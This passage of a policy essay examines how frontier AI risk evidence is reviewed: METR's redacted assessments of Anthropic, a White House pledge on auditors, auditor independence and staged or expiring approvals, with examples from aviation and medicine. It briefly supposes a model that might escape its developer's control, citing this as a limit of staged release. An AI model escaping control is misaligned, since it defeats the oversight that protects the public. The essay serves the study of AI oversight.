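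That is a serious reason, since faster competitors could make AI more dangerous. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement with little means of checking it, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Jackson and colleagues recommend disclosure in tiers. Under American nuclear rules, for instance, companies give the NRC their full proprietary models and publish versions with the trade secrets removed. A government office with a legal duty of confidentiality could review the AI evidence in the same way and provide a second judgement.

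Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before there are standards to audit against. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits.

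The agreement behind these dates also does not specify who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define independence or set rules for conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with reviews of very different rigour. An auditor might assess controls it helped to design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from strict qualifications, but the agreement does have this gap. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another auditor, adds that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

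### How independent the reviewers are

Auditors can give falsely favorable reports when the companies they audit hire them, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found. Factories there had to pay private firms to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in a 2013 article, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, that the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much each one mattered.

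METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and computing tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But a reviewer also depends on a company if it needs the company's permission to do the next review. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships influenced how it designed the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this, but a regulator would want a reviewer who doesn't have to weigh candour against its relationship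 with the company.

METR criticises the companies it works with, as its May review of Anthropic's evidence on automated research showed. It published both the original review and a version updated for Anthropic's planned changes. This is reassuring, but METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion, and a review that rejected a company's conclusion would be a harder test of METR's willingness to criticise.

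Ajeya Cotra of METR argues more generally, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge their work and companies can't get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators. Cotra also doubts that "auditing" is the right word yet, because companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and thinks reviewers should mostly produce new evidence. The November redactions show the limits of asking evaluators to publish, since the most useful evidence may be what a company least wants to make public.

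A regulator could assign the reviewers, pay them from a levy on developers and guarantee their access by law. A developer then could not drop a critical reviewer or reward a lenient one. But few organisations can currently evaluate the most advanced models, so the same reviewers would assess every company and would tend to make the same mistakes at each.

### Approvals that widen or expire

An official can approve a system for a limited number of users and a limited time, instead of refusing it or approving it permanently for everyone. Suppose that full release would carry a misuse risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit, though nobody knows this yet. If misuse rises in proportion to the number of users, giving the system to 1% of them for six months carries a risk of about 1 in 200,000. The developer can use that time to test its predictions about filters and incidents. This doesn't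 work for a model that might escape its developer's control, because one copy could be enough to cause the harm.

Aviation regulators have widened an approval in this way for a disaster too rare to measure directly. Twin-engine airliners in the United States once had to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case an engine failed. For aircraft with reliable engines, regulators raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. Engines could shut down at most about 0.05 times per 1,000 engine-hours to qualify for 120 minutes, and 0.02 times for 180. At the stricter rate, the chance that one engine stops on an eight-hour flight is about 3 in 10,000, and the chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is 6 in 100,000. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 1 in 50 million that both engines stop, compared with 1 in 12 million under the two-hour rule,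 so the calculated risk fell even though planes could fly further from airports.

Regulators could do this because single engine failures are common enough to count and two engines mostly fail independently. A developer with two separate safeguards could try the same approach by counting how often each fails, if it could show that one failure doesn't make the other more likely.

Approvals can also expire. The European Union gives some urgently needed medicines a one-year conditional authorisation, which the company must renew annually while it completes agreed studies. An expiry date suits AI because a risk estimate can be out of date within months as attackers learn and users connect models to new tools. It also puts the burden on the developer to produce new evidence, rather than on the regulator to find a reason to withdraw a permanent approval.

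Companies tend to miss deadlines for evidence once their product is on sale. Many American drug companies that received accelerated approval finished the required follow-up trials years late, and in 2022 Congress let the FDA require that such a trial be under way before approval. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to widen a release until the tests due at the next stage had begun. It would need to do this early, because refusing to renew an approval becomes much harder once millions of people depend on the system.
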